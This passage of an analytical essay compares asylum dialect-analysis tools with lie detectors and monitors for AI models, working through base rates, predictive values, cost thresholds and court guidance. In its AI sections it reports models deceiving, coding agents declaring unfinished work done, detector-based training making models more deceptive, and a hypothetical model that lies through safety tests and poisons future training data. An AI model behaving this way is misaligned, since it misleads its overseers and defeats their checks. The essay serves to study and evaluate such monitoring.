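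That limitation is more serious for deception than for ordinary texts. To make language analysts' mistakes independent, an evaluator would want to adjust for how long each speaker had lived abroad and what the parents spoke at home. But this information usually comes from the applicant, whose account is in doubt. With a language model, the evaluator would want to know whether the written reasoning leaves out the decisive step. The text can't show that, because a model that is hiding something may write the same words as one that isn't.

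A more cautious approach is to estimate a range for the base rate. Egami and Shin describe recent work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that calculates the highest and lowest base rates consistent with the labels, without assuming any limit on how much the labellers' mistakes overlap. This still requires some outside information about how accurate the labellers are.

### Adding a few known answers

A small sample with ground truth removes most of the guesswork from estimating error rates. In the example where B copies half of A's verdicts, suppose the evaluator picks 200 of the 10,000 claims at random and establishes whether each is true. About 60 will be false and 140 true. A's sensitivity in the sample should be near 70%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, which is enough to reject the latent class estimate of 87%. C's should be near 90%, with a margin of about 8 points, so the estimate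 of 65% can be rejected too.

The evaluator can then use the sample to correct results for the whole caseload. A flags 35% of all claims. If A flags five percentage points more claims in the sample than are really false, the corrected base rate is 30%. Egami and Shin explain that methods of this kind need no assumptions about how the judges go wrong, but the researcher must draw the sample with known probabilities and have accurate answers for every case in it.

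The sample of cases to be checked has to include some on which all the judges agree, because mistakes they share don't show up as disagreement. An evaluator with a limited budget may check disputed cases more often, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the error estimate gives more weight to the kinds of cases that were less likely to be picked.

Few asylum offices could carry out such a check on their own caseload. They could choose 200 undocumented applicants at random, but inquiries would succeed for only some of them, probably those with relatives or school records within reach, so the verified cases would again not be a random sample. Documented volunteers are a more practical source of known answers, though their speech may be easier to classify than that of people who spent years on the move.

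For language models, the difficulty depends on what the lie is about. Researchers can draw a random sample of a model's factual answers and check both the facts and what the model normally says. They cannot yet do this for statements about a model's own aims, because nobody can supply the correct answers even for a small sample. If five detectors all judge such a statement honest, the evaluator still doesn't know whether they are all correct or all making the same mistake.

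## What one result is worth at different base rates

An officer who receives a positive result needs to know its predictive value, the probability that it is right. This depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and also on the share of people tested who are making false claims. The same tool's positive results can therefore be mostly right at one office and mostly wrong at another where false claims are rarer.

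### From error rates to predictive value

Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. With b for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity,

predictive value = (b × Se) / (b × Se + (1 − b) × (1 − Sp))

The numerator is the share of all cases that the tool flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

Suppose a dialect tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%. (The 85% that BAMF reports for DIAS measures how often the software chose the same dialect group as experts, not sensitivity or specificity.) If 100 of 1,000 applicants make false claims, the tool flags 85 of them. It also flags 15% of the 900 truthful applicants, which is 135 people. Only 85 of the 220 flags, or 39%, are right. If 500 of the 1,000 applicants make false claims, 425 of the 500 flags, or 85%, are right.

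| False claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Predictive value | False claims among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 147 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 85 | 135 | 39% | 1.9% |
| 300 | 255 | 105 | 71% | 7% |
| 500 | 425 | 75 | 85% | 15% |

The predictive value equals the tool's 85% accuracy only in the bottom row. Anyone who takes 85% accuracy to mean that a particular finding is 85% certain is assuming, probably without noticing, that half of all claims are false.

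The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is false divided by the probability that it is true:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a flag is Se / (1 − Sp), or 0.85 / 0.15, which is about 5.7. Its numerator is the probability of a flag when the claim is false, so a ratio above 1 counts against the applicant, the reverse of the ratio given earlier for speech features. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 9 before the flag. Multiplying by 5.7 gives odds of 0.63, which is the same 39% probability as before.

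In this form of the rule, tests on speakers of known origin can supply the likelihood ratio, but the odds before the result have to come from everything else known about the case and about similar applicants. Hoskin and colleagues likewise want the linguist to state how strongly the speech supports the claimed origin, and the asylum authority to judge whether the applicant's whole story is credible. A linguist who has only a recording cannot know how probable it is that the claim is false.

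Officials rarely know the base rate either. Matras (2018) reports that Britain granted asylum or another form of protection to 86% of Syrian applicants in the year to March 2017. If every grant was correct, at most 14% of the claims were false, and fewer than half of the illustrative tool's flags would be right. But the exact share of applicants who had a language analysis is unknown, and officials may have selected the more doubtful applicants for it.

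### When lies are rare

For AI models, the base rate may be far lower. After Cooney and colleagues corrected its cut-off, the Apollo probe had a sensitivity of about 73.2% and a false positive rate of about 1% on role-play. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a million answers contain 100 lies. At those rates, the probe would flag 73 of the lies and 9,999 honest answers, so about 0.7% of its flags would be right.

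The probe's likelihood ratio is 73, much higher than the dialect tool's 5.7, but the starting odds that an answer is a lie are 1 to 9,999. For half of its flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the probe could wrongly flag only about one honest answer in 14,000. The flags are still useful because an auditor would find most of the lies by reading 10,000 answers instead of a million, provided the auditor has some other way of recognising a lie.

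The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and real rates depend heavily on what counts as a lie. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to look for agents that oversold their success, for instance by declaring unfinished work done, and found severe cases in 1.8% of the sessions in a public dataset. At that base rate, 57% of the probe's flags would be correct if its error rates stayed the same. But overselling includes overconfidence, so outright lies were presumably rarer.

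OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced much smaller numbers. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from staff deliberately testing it, and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, so the false positive rate at the moderate level must also be below about one in 10,000. A 1% rate would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts. The alert count can't be used to estimate sensitivity because it leaves out whatever the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor caught every incident that employees reported separately, but employees can report only the incidents they notice.

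In the best-known example of this arithmetic, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, who take a polygraph test with an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90. With a cut-off low enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so 0.5% of those who fail are spies. With a higher cut-off, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

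The stricter version classifies over 99.5% of the employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. The committee also thought an index of 0.90 was better than anyone could expect from real polygraph screening.

The National Research Council advised agencies that screen employees with the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors can use a weak screening test because they can follow it with a more accurate one, but the Council found no such second test for the polygraph. BAMF has a possible second test for DIAS, a full analysis by a human expert, but restricts it to exceptional cases. The published evidence does not show how much more accurate the expert would be.

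### Estimating the base rate from the share flagged

An office that knows its tool's error rates can work backwards from the number of flags to the base rate. The share flagged, f, consists of correct flags and wrongful ones:

f = b × Se + (1 − b) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for b gives

b = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

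Sprakab's manager estimated that the firm supported about 60% of applicants, a figure the UK Supreme Court quotes. If we count the other 40% as flags, although some may have been inconclusive, the estimated base rate depends almost entirely on what we assume about the analysts.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated base rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 39% | 92% |
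| 85% | 85% | 36% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% | 64% | 95% |
| 90% | 70% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The analysts could have produced the same 40% if nearly two thirds of the applicants were lying and the analysts missed many of them, or if nobody was lying and the analysts wrongly rejected two people in five. So the manager's figure is weak evidence that the firm treated applicants fairly. It also pools work for several countries' immigration services, including those of Canada, Sweden and Australia, which may have sent Sprakab very different kinds of cases.

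The correction can produce impossible answers. The share flagged is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the false positive rate, so it has to lie between them. The Bristol Vaccine Centre's software documentation warns that the formula doesn't work outside that range and that exact error rates are very hard to obtain. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* explains that an estimate below zero or above one means the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

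The Home Office's *Language analysis testing of asylum applicants* (2011) reports results from a pilot that ran from 2008 to 2010. Analysts judged that 3% of the tested applicants who claimed to be Afghan were probably Pakistani, and that 58% of those who claimed to be Palestinian were probably Egyptian. If the analysts' sensitivity and specificity on the Afghan claims had both been 85%, the estimated base rate of Pakistanis among those applicants would be minus 17%, which is impossible. Unless the analysts did worse than chance, they must have wrongly called at most about 3% of genuine Afghans Pakistani. There is no reason to think the same error rate held for Palestinians, whose language and likely alternative origin were different.

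The Home Office itself treated the analysts' results as correct. In a 2007 pilot with 102 people who claimed to be Somali, analysts placed 51% in Kenya. They also placed everyone who said they spoke Bajuni there. From these results, the department estimated that perhaps 16% of the previous year's Somali applicants "were actually Kenyans". By the end of the later pilot, the share placed in Kenya had dropped to 17%.

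If the analysts' sensitivity and specificity were both 85% throughout, the base rate fell from 51% to 3%, and the predictive value of a finding against a Somali applicant fell from 86% to 14%. If both were 95%, the predictive value fell only from 95% to 75%. A caseworker who read identically worded reports in 2007 and 2010 should have trusted the later one less, but could not have known by how much.

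AI developers estimate base rates from large samples of conversations, and the same correction applies to these estimates. OpenAI took about 100,000 public conversations, had five of its models write a new final reply to each, and used a judge model to grade the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. It then compared the results with estimated rates in real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a related method, which forecasts a new model's behaviour by having it answer conversations from real use before release.

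Both methods avoid guessing what people will ask a model. But if a judge wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 and the true rate of some misbehaviour is one in 10,000, the measured rate will be about ten times too high. If the same judge is also used to measure the rate in real use, the two estimates can agree closely and both be wrong.

### Testing people on suspicion

Asylum offices choose which applicants to test. The Home Office found that language analysis covered about 5% of asylum cases in its two study periods, and warned that officials had not chosen those cases randomly. This selection should make a tool's flags more reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and officers become suspicious of 60 of the false claims and 180 of the true ones. If they send only those 240 for testing, the base rate of false claims rises from 10% to 25%. A tool with a sensitivity and specificity of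 85% then flags 51 of the 60 false claims and 27 of the 180 true ones, so 65% of its flags are right, compared with 39% if it tested all 1,000.

That calculation holds only if the tool is as accurate on the people officers suspect as on everyone else. It may well be less accurate on them, because the Home Office's listed grounds for suspicion include being unable to speak the main language of the place an applicant claims to come from, or speaking it inconsistently. A truthful applicant who comes from a border region or grew up in two countries is more likely both to make an officer suspicious and to get a wrong result from the tool. Verfassungsblog makes this objection to DIAS, which BAMF uses when an applicant's origin is unclear.

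If the tool wrongly flags 40% of the truthful people under suspicion, instead of 15%, it produces 72 wrongful flags alongside the 51 correct ones. Only 41% of its flags are then correct, barely more than if the office had tested everyone with the tool's normal error rates. Polygraph tests may have a similar problem for a different reason. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people whom others believe guilty may show the bodily responses expected of liars.

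An officer can also count the same evidence twice. In odds, the correct calculation is

odds after both = odds at the start × ratio for the suspicion × ratio for the test among people already under suspicion

In the example, the officer's suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 3, since officers suspect 60% of false claimants and 20% of truthful ones. It raises the odds that the claim is false from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. Multiplying those odds by the tool's usual likelihood ratio of 5.7 raises the probability to 65%. But if the officer became suspicious on hearing an Egyptian *g*, and the analyst's finding rests on the same sound, the finding adds little new evidence, so the second ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays near 25%.

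Some reports have made this mistake easier by assessing more than language. Sprakab's report on a woman whose case reached the UK Supreme Court concluded "with certainty" that her Somali came from Kenya. It also said that she knew too little about her home area and that her knowledge sounded rehearsed. If an officer orders a test because an applicant knows little about home, a report like this repeats the officer's own doubt with an expert's authority. Sprakab later changed its form to state that any assessment of knowledge is separate from the language analysis.

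Officials need to know how much the test adds to the evidence they already have. The National Research Council found essentially no research on this for the polygraph. For language analysis, officers could record their reasons for doubt before the test, and researchers could then measure the tool's false positive rate on truthful people who had raised the same doubts.

### Percentages for several dialects

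A DIAS report that gives percentages for several dialects appears to include this arithmetic already. Suppose an applicant who claims to be Syrian gets a report of 85% Gulf, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi Arabic. To turn a comparison of sounds into probabilities, the software has to assume how common each dialect is among the people tested. If it treats all of them as equally common, and its percentages are accurate for such a mix, the report means that the recorded speech is 8.5 times as likely if the speaker's dialect is Gulf as if it is Levantine.

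An officer may have good reason to start from different base rates. If 90% of applicants who tell a similar story really speak Levantine Arabic, the officer should multiply each dialect's share of those applicants by its percentage in the report, then rescale the products so that they add up to 100%.

| Dialect | Share among similar applicants | Percentage in the report | Probability after the report |
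|---|---|---|---|
| Levantine | 90% | 10% | 67% |
| Gulf | 5% | 85% | 31% |
| Maghrebi | 5% | 5% | 2% |

The applicant probably does speak Levantine Arabic, although the report put the chance at 10%. An officer can't make this correction without knowing what mix the software assumes, and the correction won't fix percentages that were inaccurate to begin with.

The meaning of the report also depends on which alternative the officer is considering. The report gives only 10% to Levantine Arabic, but it gives nothing to Egyptian Arabic, so if the officer is deciding between Syria and Egypt, it is evidence that the applicant comes from Syria.

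### Scores carried over from one population to another

A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases that score 80% are lies. Calibration holds for the population in which it was checked, but not necessarily for others. If half the cases in that population were lies, a score of 80% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. Where only 10% of cases are lies, the same likelihood ratio gives a 31% probability that a case with that score is a lie.

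Published figures for AI monitors have the same limitation. According to a summary by AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning found deception in about 4.8% of responses from the model o3 and 2.1% from its successor, GPT-5-thinking. The monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses, and 81% of its flags were right.

With the same error rates, the monitor's flags are less reliable when the models deceive less often. Suppose OpenAI had measured the 81% on a sample in which 4.8% of responses were deceptive. The monitor's false positive rate would be about 1%. If only 2.1% of responses were deceptive, 64% of its flags would be right, down from 81%. If one in 10,000 were deceptive, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

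Anyone who knows both base rates can correct for a change from one to the other. The correction fails if the error rates change too, and *Telling FIBS* (2026) shows how much they can. The paper set each probe's cut-off to flag 5% of the honest answers in a held-out set of 2,500. It then applied the probes to a different task, in which a model had seen an answer key and was asked whether it would have given the same answer without it. On most of the larger models, one probe, the axial probe, caught 53% to 97% of the lies and wrongly flagged 0% to 7% of honest answers, close to the intended 5%.

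On two smaller models, that probe and another wrongly flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers. At 97%, even a probe that caught every lie would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, so a flag would barely change the probability of a lie at any base rate. At 20%, the ratio could be at most 5, compared with a maximum of 20 at the intended 5%. If one answer in ten is a lie, that lowers the best possible predictive value from 69% to 36%. An evaluator can't detect this change from the cut-off, and so has to measure the false positive rate again on answers known to be honest whenever a probe is moved to a new model or task.

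## Setting a threshold when the two errors have different costs

An officer who knew the exact probability that a claim was false would still have to decide whether it was high enough to act on. That depends on how bad it is to disbelieve an honest person compared with believing a liar.

Let p be the probability that the claim is false, A the cost of a false alarm (acting against an honest subject) and M the cost of a miss (failing to act against a dishonest one). Acting does harm only if the claim is true, so its average cost is (1 − p) × A. Doing nothing costs p × M on average. Acting is the better choice when

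p × M > (1 − p) × A

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is enough to judge how many times worse one error is than the other. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

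The illustrative dialect tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, so a flag has a predictive value of 71% where 30% of claims are false. That is enough to justify refusal if the two errors are equally bad, but far too little if a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant. With that ratio, a flag alone would justify refusal only where at least 64% of all claims were false.

### When a flag only leads to questions

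BAMF intends a DIAS mismatch to prompt more specific questions at the hearing, not a refusal, so the threshold for acting on one is lower. Suppose a wrongful grant counts as 1 unit of harm, a wrongful refusal as 10, and extra questioning as 0.05 for the time and distress involved. Suppose also that the questioning exposes half of the false claims. Questioning an honest applicant then adds 0.05 units of harm, and questioning a dishonest one prevents a net 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The threshold for questioning is therefore a 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 10% probability that the claim is false, compared with 91% for refusal.

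But that assumes the extra questions never hurt an honest applicant. Suppose 5% of the honest people who face them are refused when they otherwise would not have been, perhaps because they contradict themselves under pressure or because the officer has stopped believing them. This adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the cost of a false alarm and raises the threshold to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45), or 55%. So an office that uses its tool only to prompt questions still needs to know how often those questions lead to wrongful refusals. According to Verfassungsblog, BAMF cannot say precisely how it weighs the DIAS result in the final decision.

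### The costs in asylum cases

The worst result of a false alarm is that a state returns a refugee to persecution, which can mean torture or death and cannot be undone. Other honest applicants spend months in detention or years in appeals. The harm can also begin before anyone decides the claim. Manzotti explains that the EU's new asylum rules send applicants through a border procedure with fewer safeguards if they come from countries whose nationals rarely get protection or if they appear to be hiding their nationality. She expects officials to use a European dialect tool in the screening that comes first, where applicants can have an objection noted but cannot challenge what officials record. A wrong result would then make a refusal more likely and harder to overturn.

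When an office wrongly grants protection, the state supports someone who has no right to it, and in rare cases that person is dangerous. The error may also reduce public trust. Manzotti traces DIAS partly to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian. A loss of trust can also harm refugees if a government responds by restricting asylum.

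A 2011 Home Office study estimated some of these costs. It put support for an applicant at up to £140 a week, detention at £120 a night and an appeal at about £970. Its lists of costs and benefits don't include the cost of wrongly refusing a refugee, which is understandable because the study was mainly about costs to the border agency. But its figures can't be used to set a threshold, because leaving out that cost amounts to setting A to zero. The threshold would then also be zero, and the rule would be to refuse everyone.

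### The standard of proof as a choice between errors

A standard of proof is also a threshold. If an official must accept any claim that has at least a probability s of being true, the implied cost ratio is

A / M = (1 − s) / s

Under the balance of probabilities (s = 50%), a wrongful refusal counts as just as bad as a wrongful grant. Under a standard of 10%, it counts as nine times as bad.

Courts have set the standard for the risk of persecution well below 50%. In 1987 the US Supreme Court reasoned that a person with a one-in-ten chance of persecution could have a well-founded fear of it. Later that year, Britain's highest court required a reasonable degree of likelihood of persecution. These low standards make sense if refusing a refugee is much worse than protecting someone who would have been safe.

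But they apply to what would happen after a return, whereas an applicant's origin is a fact about the past. Manzotti describes the balance of probabilities as the standard that refugee decisions generally require. Britain used to apply its lower standard to past facts as well, but in 2022 Parliament raised it to the balance of probabilities for part of the test. Under the formula, this standard treats the two errors as equally bad on those points.

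The benefit of the doubt covers facts that an applicant can't document. Under EU law, applicants who have made a genuine effort, explained what is missing and given a coherent account don't need papers for every point, provided they are credible in general. An inconclusive language report should therefore not defeat a claim. A report that wrongly contradicts the applicant can both count against the stated origin and weaken the general credibility on which the benefit of the doubt depends.

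Manzotti argues that BAMF demands more certainty from applicants than from its own software, DIAS. BAMF uses DIAS unless documents put identity beyond doubt, although the government reported a recognition rate of only 75% for languages other than Arabic in 2022. Her objection is only partly fair, because running a cheap check on many people is reasonable if the result leads only to harmless questions. It is much stronger if the result later counts against the applicant at the hearing, where BAMF has no published threshold.

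### The case for deterrence

The cost rule assumes a fixed number of false claims. Supporters of testing can argue that tests also deter false claims, so a tool may prevent many more wrongful grants than it catches. The Home Office put the total cost of an asylum seeker at roughly £5,000 to £25,000, and the cost of a language analysis at £350 or £700. Even with the lowest saving and the more expensive test, testing would pay for itself if it deterred one false claim for every seven tests.

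The Home Office looked for a deterrent effect by comparing applications from April to September 2008 with those from the same months of 2009. Applications from the six nationalities it tested most fell by 21%, compared with 11% for all nationalities. The table shows the four of these six with the largest percentage falls or the most applicants.

| Claimed nationality | Tests, 2008 | Applications, 2008 | Applications, 2009 | Change |
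|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 324 | 642 | 450 | −30% |
| Eritrean | 81 | 1,104 | 670 | −39% |
| Afghan | 23 | 1,675 | 1,613 | −4% |
| Kuwaiti | 10 | 79 | 42 | −47% |

Eritreans account for 434 of the 770 fewer applications from the six nationalities, yet the number of tests was only 7% of Eritrean applications in the 2008 period. Excluding Eritreans, the fall is 13%, close to the overall figure. The Somali figures fit deterrence better, since there was about one test for every two applications. But Somali applications had already been falling by an average of 13% in the three years before 2008.

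The Home Office concluded that it had no evidence on whether language analysis deterred false claims. Wars, policies and conditions in other countries also affect how many people come. Even if language analysis did reduce applications, some of the people it deterred may have been refugees. Deterrence is also a poor reason to tolerate wrongful refusals, because an Egyptian considering a false claim to be Syrian worries about being caught, and refusing real Syrians does not make that more likely.

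### The costs when the suspect is a model

For an AI developer, the worst miss is a model with dangerous aims that passes its safety tests by lying. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a model that later poisons the training data of future models. It proposes using lie detectors mainly in tests of a model's aims, because a developer who finds a problem there can retrain the model and test it again. The detectors could also monitor a model after release, but FAR.AI thinks relying on them alone would be risky for a model that nobody trusts.

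The cost of a false alarm depends heavily on what the flag triggers. Suppose it costs 1 to have a person read an answer, 200 to halt an agent's useful work, and 1,000 to miss a dangerous lie. If the reader always recognises a lie in time, the threshold for reading an answer is 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. The threshold for halting the work is 200 / 1,200, or about 17%. In the earlier example with one lie in 10,000 answers, about 0.7% of the Apollo probe's flags were right. A flagged answer is therefore worth reading, but that rate is far below the threshold for a halt. This is enough for what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope, that a detector will be one useful signal among several.

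The number of reviewers also limits the false positive rate. A team that can read only 1,000 of a million honest answers needs a rate of at most 0.1%, however harmful a missed lie would be. Researchers often set the cut-off at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, without weighing the harm of each kind of error. FAR.AI has asked AI companies to say whether speed, accuracy or the false positive rate matters most to them, because outside researchers do not know.

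Smith and colleagues also mention using detectors during training, where a missed lie does a different kind of harm because training then rewards it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests a method in which a model learns from pairs of answers after a labeller has marked the better one. The detector sends suspicious answers to an expensive labeller who prefers the truth and the rest to a cheap one who tends to prefer a lie. When the detector caught 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest Llama model's answers after training were deceptive and escaped detection, compared with 14% for the largest. Training with a poor detector can make a model more deceptive. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, reports that more than 80% of responses became deceptive.

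This is a reason to set a low cut-off for training, but a low cut-off can overwhelm the expensive labellers. At a cut-off that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. The project's summary gives much higher rates for detectors trained on other data, 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. If half of the honest answers go to the expensive labellers, the method saves little money.

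A version without the expensive labeller penalises every flagged answer, including truthful answers that the detector flags by mistake. Under the study's scoring, a wrongly flagged truthful answer would lose to an undetected lie about 95% of the time. Even so, the researchers found no increase in deception when the detector flagged roughly half of the honest answers.

The likely explanation is that the detector also flagged 99% of the lies. If its mistakes on the two answers in a pair are unrelated, the truthful answer would still score higher in about 69% of pairs, down from 87% with the expensive labeller. The result may not hold for ordinary training, because every pair in the experiment contained one truthful and one deceptive answer. The researchers also did not check whether the punished models became worse at other things. In their summary, which is more cautious than the paper, they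 warn that a high false positive rate could make the cheap version worse than the full one.

### Which mistakes come to light

Franco A.'s case became a scandal, and Germany introduced DIAS and two other identification tools in the same period. If Germany wrongly sends a refugee away, a similar reaction is unlikely, because the officials who made the decision will probably never learn of the mistake.

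When one kind of error comes to light more often than the other, the threshold that officials apply can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose officials believe that a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant, but 20% of wrongful grants come to light and only 1% of wrongful refusals do. If they respond only to the mistakes they hear about, a wrongful refusal has a weight of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and a wrongful grant has a weight of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Their threshold for refusing falls from 91% to 33%.

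Bail decisions have a similar problem. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, points out that a court can see whether a released defendant commits another crime, but never whether a jailed one would have. A judge who wants to avoid visible mistakes can jail more people. In asylum cases, appeals discourage excessive refusals, because they expose some wrongful ones and embarrass the office. But they expose only the refusals of people who manage to appeal, and usually only before those people are removed.

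A reviewer who opens an answer flagged by an AI monitor and finds nothing wrong knows at once that the alert wasted their time, but a lie the monitor missed may never surface. This creates pressure to raise the cut-off until the alerts stop being a nuisance. A developer can counter this by planting known lies among the answers and counting how many the monitor misses. An asylum office could follow up a random sample of refusals as carefully as it investigates suspected fraud, though it would not be able to trace everyone.

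### How people use a machine's verdict

The consequences of a flag also depend on what people do with it. People may rely too much on automated advice (automation bias) or reject advice that is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,040 people each read a short statement about someone's weekend plans and judged whether it was a lie. They knew that half of the statements were lies and earned 50p for a correct answer. An accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

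People working alone accused the writer of lying 19% of the time. When everyone saw an algorithm's verdict, accusations rose to 30%. Another group could buy the verdict for 5p, and about a third did. When the verdict was that the statement was a lie, 85% of buyers made the accusation, compared with 40% of those who got the same verdict without asking. In a further group, people who asked for the verdict but did not get it made accusations at about the same rate as people who had not asked, so the buyers were probably not just more suspicious by nature.

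The algorithm caught 81% of the lies but cleared only 53% of the true statements. Following it was still sensible in the experiment because half of the statements were lies and both errors had the same effect on payment. Of the statements it flagged as lies, 63% were lies, which is above the threshold of 50%. If only one statement in ten had been a lie, that share would have fallen to 16%, and people who still followed the algorithm would mostly have accused honest writers.

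These were members of the public making a quick decision about a stranger, and professionals seem less easily influenced. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their real work. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave cadets at the US military academy and a comparable group from the public advice on identifying military targets. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, which Kahn and colleagues suggest may be due to military education and exposure to AI. They also warn that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

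Field studies are also fairly reassuring. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised trial of risk scores in real courts, where judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time and their error rates did not change significantly. *Better Together?* (2025) studied child protection workers who saw a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. The high-scoring children they chose not to investigate later came to no more harm than average, which suggests the workers usually had a good reason to overrule the score.

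Asylum officers may do worse than these professionals, because they seldom learn who was telling the truth and so rarely find out when the tool is wrong. Verfassungsblog reports that BAMF does not specifically train its staff about automation bias. Manzotti doubts that an interviewer can read a DIAS result before the hearing without being prejudiced by it. Researchers could measure the effect by giving officers closed files of people with known origins and randomly adding a report that supports or contradicts each claim. Among truthful applicants, the difference in refusal rates between the two kinds of report would give the figure that the earlier example put at 5%.

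### Reporting results when people disagree about costs

Officials won't agree on a cost ratio. *Man and machine* cites studies in which asylum judges made very different decisions even though cases were assigned to them at random. An evaluator can show which cut-off is best at each ratio without settling the disagreement.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are false. With a low cut-off, a tool has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, so it misses 45 false claims and wrongly flags 105 honest applicants. With a high cut-off, it has 50% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so it misses 150 false claims and wrongly flags 14 honest applicants. Without the tool, the office accepts all 300 false claims. The table gives the total cost if every flag leads to refusal, counting each wrongful grant as a cost of 1.

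| Cost of one wrongful refusal | Low cut-off | High cut-off | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **150** | 164 | 300 |
| 5 | 570 | **220** | 300 |
| 10 | 1,095 | **290** | 300 |
| 20 | 2,145 | 430 | **300** |

The high cut-off is best for anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is between about 1.2 and 10.7 times as bad as a wrongful grant. An official who puts the ratio at 3 and another who puts it at 9 can therefore agree on the cut-off. Someone who puts it at 20 should oppose any use of the tool for refusals.

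These ranges depend on error rates that nobody has measured well. If the specificity at the high cut-off is 95%, the tool wrongly flags 35 honest applicants and is worse than no tool once the ratio exceeds 4.3. A test on 200 truthful speakers could easily fail to distinguish 95% from 98%. The ranges also depend on the base rate. If the specificity is 98% but only 100 of the 1,000 claims are false, the high cut-off is better than no tool only at ratios below about 2.8. An evaluator should therefore publish the table for several plausible base rates and for both ends of the margin of error.

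## What courts and regulators ask before relying on such evidence

Choosing a cut-off matters only if the law lets officials use the tool and act on its results. Permission is about whether an authority may run the tool on someone. Admissibility is about whether a judge may hear the result, and weight is about how much the result should count.

American law on polygraphs varies by setting and jurisdiction. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from testing their staff with one but exempts government agencies. Courts-martial may not admit polygraph results. New Mexico's courts may admit them if the examiner and the test meet certain conditions, and the jury then decides how much weight to give them.

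Tribunals hearing British asylum appeals may receive evidence that an ordinary court would exclude, as the UK Supreme Court explained in 2014, so admissibility is rarely in dispute. The argument over language reports is mostly about how much weight they deserve.

### The guidance in RB

In 2010 three judges of the Upper Tribunal used the case of RB, a woman who said she was a Somali Bajuni, to give general guidance on Sprakab's reports. As the UK Supreme Court recounts, they accepted that she should win if she was Bajuni, so the case depended heavily on how well she knew the group's language. They had four Sprakab reports and heard from the firm's manager, one analyst and two linguists, whom her lawyer could cross-examine.

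Her own expert, a Swahili teacher from the University of London, wrote two reports but died shortly before the hearing. Nurse's critique of Sprakab reached the judges only after the hearing, and they declined to treat him as an expert witness because nobody had cross-examined him on the disputed facts. The judges therefore heard no expert criticize the firm's methods in live testimony. They rejected her appeal and gave considerable weight to her poor knowledge of Bajuni, which they found both in the reports and in her answers at the hearing.

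The judges said in their guidance that if a clear, detailed and reasoned report reached its conclusion with certainty or near certainty, "little more" would be required to decide whether the applicant had the history claimed. They also warned that no analyst is infallible and insisted that the applicant's side must receive the recording in good time. Sprakab's staff could remain anonymous unless there was a very good reason to name them. The Court of Appeal broadly supported this approach in 2012.

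The reliance on certainty is the weak point, because the tribunal had no data on whether findings marked "certain" are right more often than those marked "likely". If a firm writes "with certainty" in nearly every adverse report, as in those Nurse had seen, the phrase cannot distinguish strong findings from weak ones. In RB's case, two of the four reports expressed certainty but the last and most detailed apparently did not, and the judgment did not discuss why.

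### MN and KY

The guidance soon affected two other people who said they came from Mogadishu. MN, a man, and KY, a woman, both said they belonged to the Benadiri, a Somali minority. Sprakab placed their speech in Kenya, and the Home Office refused them asylum. Everyone agreed that KY was entitled to asylum if her account was true.

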